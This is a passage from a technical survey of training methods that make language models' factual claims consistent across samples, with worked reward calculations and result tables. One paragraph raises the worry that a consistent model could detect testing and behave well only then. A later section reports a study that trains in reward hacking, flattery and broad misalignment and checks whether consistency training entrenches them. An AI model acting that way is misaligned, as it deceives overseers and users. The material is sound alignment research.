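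Users who send separate requests get independent starting points, so their answers would still disagree 18% of the time in this example. "Without a trade-off" is therefore accurate for the quality of each answer, but the method doesn't separate wording from facts.

### Where the trade-off comes from

Part of the trade-off between variety and accuracy arises because one temperature controls every token. The gains from Dynamic Focus Decoding suggest that treating tokens differently can improve both, though probably only a little. This part of the trade-off also shrinks when the model is more certain of the fact. A year with a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1 still has 97% at temperature 2, while the choice of adjective varies much more. Putting the facts in the prompt has a similar effect, at least in the larger models that Yang and colleagues tested.

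If a model is uncertain about a fact, changing the sampling method can't determine which answer is right. For only the wording to vary, the model has to give the same answer every time or state its probabilities.

Questions with several good answers cause a different conflict, which no sampling method can remove. If a model is asked to name any Spanish-speaking country, a test for identical claims would penalize it for answering Peru on one run and Chile on another. When asked for the most populous one, it should always answer Mexico, but a diversity test would penalize it for doing so. Jain and colleagues argue that the reported trade-off between diversity and quality may partly result from using the same measures for every task. That seems right for these questions, and the remedy is to decide what may vary before choosing a temperature or a score.

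The decision then depends on classifying each question correctly. Jain and colleagues warn that a model that applies the wrong kind of variety to an encyclopedia question could misrepresent historical events to avoid repetition.

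## Training models to keep their claims stable

If a model is unsure whether Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911 or 1910, no sampling method can resolve that uncertainty. Further training might, because it changes the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. But ordinary training scores each answer alone, so it doesn't measure whether the model's answers agree with each other.

### Scoring answers alone and together

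In supervised training, developers supply reference answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more probable. In both methods, the score of one answer usually doesn't depend on the other answers.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a model is right on 30% of runs. Its average reward is 0.3 whether the other 70% all give the same wrong answer or are spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, but the disagreement rate between two runs is 42% in the first case and 89% in the second.

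In their position paper, Pres and colleagues propose scoring answers together. For two related prompts x₁ and x₂, with answers y₁ and y₂ drawn from the model, they want training to maximise

E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

where φ is a function that scores how consistent the two answers are. In one version, φ is 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. For claim stability, the two prompts are identical and a comparator supplies φ, so the expected value is minus the disagreement rate.

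Pres and colleagues argue that some failures show up only when someone compares answers. A model that flatters its users may give each of them a reasonable-looking reply, and the fault becomes visible only when two users with opposite opinions get opposite answers. They doubt that more training data will fix this, because developers have already used most of the easily available text and the failures persist.

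They describe three ways to build consistency into training:

- *Hard constraint*: consider only models that meet the consistency requirement, and choose the one that does best on the ordinary objective.
- *Soft constraint*: add λ × E[φ] to the ordinary objective, where λ sets how much consistency counts.
- *Posterior regularisation*: find the distribution closest to the model's own that meets the requirement, and train the model towards it.

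As an example of the third, suppose a model answers 1911 on 90% of runs and 1910 on 10%, and the tolerance is 5%. The closest distribution within the tolerance gives 1911 on about 97.4% of runs. If the model had instead answered 1910 on 90% of runs, the closest distribution would give 1910 on about 97.4%.

Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the difficulty into the choice of φ. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a consistent answer, so current models can act as judges. That seems right when two answers give different years, but less so when one of them omits a warning. They suggest reducing the risk of empty or overcautious answers by also training for helpfulness, or by penalising the model for moving far from where it started. They concede that consistency could make a model too rigid for some tasks, and leave open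 how often this would happen.

Pres and colleagues also discuss a more speculative worry, that strong consistency across many situations might lead a model to represent itself as a single agent, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. They don't find this decisive, since a model that describes its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee, but they want developers to test for deception. The worry seems remote for claim stability, which requires agreement only between answers to the same prompt.

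### One training step

Several of the methods below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that already draws several answers to each prompt. With a reward for agreement, one step works like this:

1. Draw a group of answers to one prompt with different seeds.
2. Compare the claims in each pair of answers.
3. Give each answer a reward equal to the share of the other answers that make the same claims.
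4. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
5. Adjust the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less probable.

Suppose five answers give the years 1911, 1911, 1911, 1910 and 1912. Each "1911" matches two of the other four answers and gets a reward of 0.5, while the other two answers get 0. The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so each "1911" has an advantage of 0.82 and the other two answers each have an advantage of −1.22. The training step therefore makes 1911 more likely.

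This calculation doesn't use the correct year. If three answers had given 1910, the same numbers would have pushed the model towards 1910. Over many steps, the model would tend to settle on whichever answer was most common at the start.

Any constant answer earns the maximum reward of 1, whether the model always answers 1911 (the correct answer), always answers 1910, always refuses or always returns a blank page. A model that answers 1911 on 90% of runs and 1910 on the other 10% earns only 0.82.

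When all the answers in a group agree, every reward equals the group average, so the training step doesn't change the model. Agreement training therefore can't correct an error that the model already repeats in every sample.

### Long answers without an answer key

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to answers that contain many claims. Its method, ACPO, samples 30 answers to each question and treats each sentence as one claim, which takes less computation than splitting sentences further. An embedding model then groups similar sentences across the answers. An answer gains one point for each sentence whose group has at least two members and loses one point for each of its other sentences. For example, an answer with two sentences that have matches and one that has none scores 1 + 1 − 1 =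 1.

The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for *direct preference optimization*, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer to another. It minimises

−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ and Δ₋ are how much the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers have risen since training began, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two widens, and β sets how strongly the gap counts.

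Chen and colleagues used ACPO to train Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on 2,097 prompts from LongFact, then tested them on other LongFact prompts and on biographies. They compared the results with those of the untrained models and of FactAlign, a method that learns from facts checked against Wikipedia. The table gives the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, with the average number of claims per answer in brackets.

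| Model and test | Untrained | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8% (121) | 83.3% (120) | 82.1% (144) |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9% (61) | 57.1% (57) | 58.0% (68) |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0% (90) | 81.2% (114) | 84.6% (71) |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7% (88) | 47.1% (101) | 51.8% (67) |

ACPO did better than FactAlign in three of the four tests without using any outside source of facts. Phi-3-mini's answers also became shorter, with about a fifth to a quarter fewer claims, but that alone doesn't explain its gains. When the researchers trained Phi-3-mini simply to prefer its shortest answers, its biographies contained about 11 claims each, and only 42.8% of the claims were supported. Lowering the untrained model's temperature didn't help much either. At the best setting, 43.2% of its claims were supported.

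The researchers then ran a second round of training on Phi-3-mini. The average consistency score on biographies, which had risen from −5.61 to 1.27 in the first round, rose to 2.30 in the second, but the share of supported claims fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which is plausible. A developer who tracked only the consistency score would have mistaken the second round for an improvement.

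That score is also the closest they came to measuring stability across seeds, but it is a poor measure because a sentence counts as consistent if it appears in just 2 of 30 answers. If 20 answers dated a prize to 1911 and 10 dated it to 1910, both versions would earn a point. The embedding model might even group the two versions together.

### Rewards across paraphrases

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) deals with systems that search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt. Rewording a question changes which documents such a system finds. For TriviaQA, the documents retrieved for two wordings of the same question overlapped by only 32.5%.

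The researchers' method, Con-RAG, trains the model that writes the answers. It takes six paraphrases of a question, generates four answers to each, and rewards each answer for its similarity to answers to the other paraphrases. To save computation, it compares each answer with only three others. It measures similarity with BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases. For questions with short answers, the researchers added a reward for overlap with the correct answer.

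On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to different paraphrases agreed in 77.8% of pairs before training and 91.3% afterwards, as scored by a judge model. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 56% to 77%. Ordinary supervised training on the same paraphrases lowered these figures to 58.2% and 24%.

Tests of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA separate the two rewards.

| Reward | Pairs that agree | Exact matches |
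|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.0% | 42.0% |
| Agreement only | 79.0% | 51.5% |
| Correctness only | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Both | 81.8% | 60.0% |

Training for agreement alone improved accuracy here, probably because right answers recur across different wordings and documents more often than wrong ones. However, the researchers showed the correct answer to the model that wrote the paraphrases, to keep it from changing the question, so even this version of the training seems to have benefited from known answers.

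They used no answer key for questions that need long answers. On ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

These results don't show how stable the answers are across seeds. The main tests used greedy decoding to remove the effect of sampling. A further test with three kinds of sampling found that agreement across paraphrases stayed higher than the untrained system's, but it didn't compare repeated answers to the same wording. Training may well have improved seed stability too, because it compares answers sampled at temperature 1, and these can't agree reliably across paraphrases if the answers to each paraphrase vary.

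Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, also train models across prompt formats without labels. They take a strict majority vote among a model's answers to 4 to 15 versions of a question, treat the winning answer as correct, and train the model towards it on the other versions. Across 11 classification datasets, agreement rose by 11.6 percentage points on average and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9 points, though F1 didn't improve on two of the datasets. They pick the most probable label instead of sampling one, so they don't test the effect of the seed either.

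### Tying agreement to correctness

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, reward agreement only when an answer is right. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), gives each answer the reward

r = Q + λ[Qa + (1 − Q)(1 − a)]

where Q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the share of the other answers in the group that mean the same. A right answer earns more if others agree with it, and a wrong one earns more if they don't. The table compares this with a reward for agreement alone, taking 1911 as correct and λ as 1.

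| What the model does | Agreement alone | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1911 | 1 | 2 |
| Answers 1911 on 90% of runs and 1910 on 10% | 0.82 | 1.80 |
| Always answers 1910 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives ten wrong years equally often | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 1 | 0 |

The first term, Q, is essential. Without it, a model that is nearly always wrong gains most by varying its wrong answers, so training does little to move it toward the right one. When Yu and colleagues removed Q, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. In the full method, λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, so that correctness counts more at first.

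They trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, with eight answers per question, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other question sets. For each test question, they sampled 16 answers and converted their semantic entropy, H, into a confidence of e^(−H). The table shows averages across the four sets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
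|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 41.6% | 0.173 | 0.75 |
| | Correctness only | 44.9% | 0.186 | 0.77 |
| | CSR | 43.0% | 0.108 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 33.2% | 0.259 | 0.79 |
| | Correctness only | 33.8% | 0.258 | 0.78 |
| | CSR | 32.9% | 0.111 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 42.9% | 0.201 | 0.74 |
| | Correctness only | 44.3% | 0.206 | 0.75 |
| | CSR | 44.3% | 0.130 | 0.80 |

CSR made agreement a much better sign of correctness, while lowering accuracy by at most 2 points compared with training on correctness alone. Four other ways of computing confidence from the samples gave similar results.

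Yu and colleagues drew the samples needed to measure stability across seeds but didn't report a disagreement rate. Their other figures suggest that the rate rose on hard questions. On HotpotQA, Qwen was right about 24% of the time both before and after training. Before training, its confidence was generally too high, with a calibration error of 0.305, so it must have averaged roughly 0.54. Afterwards the error was 0.115, so average confidence can't have been above 0.36. Confidence is 0.5 when two meanings are equally likely and 0.33 when three are, so Qwen's answers seem to have become more varied in meaning.

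When a model doesn't know the answer, the reward encourages it to vary its answers across samples, but this variation warns only users who compare several answers. The reward also discourages a consistent "I don't know", which would be a better response, because it counts as a wrong answer that the other samples share.

### When agreement entrenches a fault

The same training that makes a false date permanent can do so with a bad habit. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, describe consistency training in general as minimising

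E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of running the model on prompt x, f extracts whatever should stay the same, and d measures the difference between the two results. The formula gives the disagreement rate when τ₁ and τ₂ are random seeds, f extracts the claims, and d is 1 if the claims differ and 0 otherwise.

One proof covers methods that draw several answers, score them and train on the best. Selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and rarer if they are less likely to have it. The increase grows with the number of answers drawn.

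Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 30% of the high-scoring answers and 10% of the low-scoring ones flatter the user. A random answer then flatters the user 20% of the time. The better of two answers is a high-scoring one 75% of the time, so it flatters the user 25% of the time (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10%). The best of four does so 28.75% of the time. If the score is how many other answers agree, the danger of selecting for a fault is greatest when the model shows that fault on most runs.

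Africa and Mani trained faults into seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault again. In five of the methods, the model produces new training examples, for instance by drawing three answers and keeping the one with the highest average token probability. The other two train the model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue, one by matching its answers and the other by matching its internal activations.

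| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer | Change from matching answers | Change from matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad examples | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Relying on irrelevant patterns in the data | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

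The paper reports 602 runs in total, but its counts for the four faults add up to 682, so the percentages in the second column are best read as approximate. The contrast between the faults is still large. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a simple habit that persists through any change in sampling or wording, while exploiting a scoring rule takes a different form each time. Consistent with this, small and large models' training examples differed about ten times as much for the scoring fault as for flattery.

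Their proposed diagnostic follows from the proof. Before training, a developer sorts sample answers by score and checks whether the fault becomes more common as the score rises. In most of their cases, it barely did. In one, the fault rate stayed between 47% and 56% across the range of scores. Selection should then have had little effect, but the faults often changed a lot, so a flat result doesn't mean the training is safe.

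Africa and Mani think the main cause is that the new examples differ as a whole from what the model would normally write. A control supports this for some faults. Training on a single greedy answer per prompt, with no selection, also reduced the scoring fault by 7.1 points. But it barely changed flattery (−0.7 points). Flattery rose by 4.2 points when the training used the most probable of three answers, and by 7.8 when the model revised its own draft. Selection or revision therefore seems to matter for flattery, which is hard to reconcile with the mostly flat scores.

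The study measured faults, not whether claims became more stable across seeds. The faults were artificial, and flattery increased mainly in base models, by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama base models and almost not at all in their instruct versions. Scores on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Africa and Mani recommend removing habits such as flattery before consistency training and testing for faults again afterwards.

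### How far outside checks can help

One option is to tie the reward to something other than the model's own answers. Correctness labels work well for this when the model is right at least sometimes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the correct one with probability p, and the reward is agreement plus γ for being correct. The correct answer gets an average reward of p + γ and the wrong one gets 1 − p, so training favours the correct answer if p is above (1 − γ)/2. This threshold is 50% without labels, 25% with γ = 0.5, and zero with γ = 1.

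Training can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct (p = 5%), a group of eight contains no correct answer 66% of the time, and the agreement reward then pushes the model further towards its error. CSR avoids this by rewarding wrong answers for disagreeing. But if all eight answers are the same wrong one, they get equal rewards under CSR too, and training doesn't change the model. Supervised training on the correct answer would still work in that case.

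Labels can also help on questions they don't cover. CSR used labels only from HotpotQA, but for all three models it had lower calibration error on all three other question sets than either the untrained model or correctness-only training. Those sets also consist of factual questions with fairly short answers, so this doesn't show that labels for trivia would help with medical advice.

Where no labels exist, developers can use a second model as a check, but it may have the same fault. When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to choose answers, flattery still increased. Replacing some training examples with ones from a larger model made training less effective at removing the scoring fault, although examples from a model of the original size helped.

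Training can also penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, and Con-RAG uses a small penalty of this kind for long answers. The penalty limits how far the model can drift towards empty text, but it also helps preserve any false belief the model started with. The researchers advise choosing the penalty's size using a small test set, with a judge model scoring the answers for accuracy, because the agreement reward is always highest with no penalty. They also suggest watching for signs of collapse, such as answers getting shorter, or sharing more wording while judged agreement falls. These signs can reveal a model that has stopped saying anything useful, but not one that gives a full, fluent and false account every time, so someone still has to check a sample of the answers against an independent source.

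### Rewarding stable claims and varied wording together

None of these methods rewards a model for both keeping its claims stable and varying its wording. Con-RAG's usual reward, BLEU, even gives higher scores to answers that share more words. On Natural Questions, the researchers replaced BLEU with BERTScore, which compares meanings. Word overlap between answers fell from 22.8 to 18.5, while judged agreement stayed about the same (59.3% and 60.1%). This shows that a model can learn to agree on content without its wording becoming as similar as it does under BLEU. The wording was still more alike than the untrained system's, which had an overlap of 14.2, but some of that increase may come from the answers containing more of the same facts.

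The diversity training that Li, Dai and Li tested comes closer, since it teaches a model several wordings of one correct answer. However, it does not penalize the model for changing its claims, and wrong answers became more varied in meaning.

A joint reward could score each answer by the share of other answers that make the same claims, plus b times the share that make the same claims in different words. The table uses b = 0.5.

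| What the model does | Same claims | Same claims, different words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, one phrasing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One claim, eight phrasings | 1 | 0.875 | 1.44 |
| Two claims at 0.9 and 0.1, eight phrasings each | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Ten claims, one phrasing each | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

As in a test, the second part must count only pairs that make the same claims. Otherwise the last model would score 0.90 on it, higher than the ideal model's 0.875.

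This reward would give 1.44 to a model that words the answer 1910 in eight different ways, even if 1910 is wrong, so it needs a term for correctness. The reward also needs a list of required claims, or the model could make its answers agree by saying less. It needs a quality check too, or the model could earn the variety reward with odd phrasing.

The comparator's task would be harder in training than in a test, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. If the comparator fails to detect dropped warnings, the model may learn to drop them. A developer should therefore use a different comparator for the final test. The number of comparisons is also a problem, because a group of eight answers has 28 pairs, which makes 280,000 comparisons for 10,000 prompts. Yu and colleagues found that a simple word-overlap test could replace their judge model with little loss of calibration, but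 that test wouldn't work here because it can't distinguish changes of wording from changes of claim.

When a model is unsure of an answer, training should reward a stated probability. Pres and colleagues describe a suitable reward, which compares the model's stated confidence with the share of its repeated answers that are correct. But such a reward may not make the stated confidence stable. Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B still gave different confidence figures for answers with the same meaning after training with RLCR, an earlier method that rewards accurate stated confidence.
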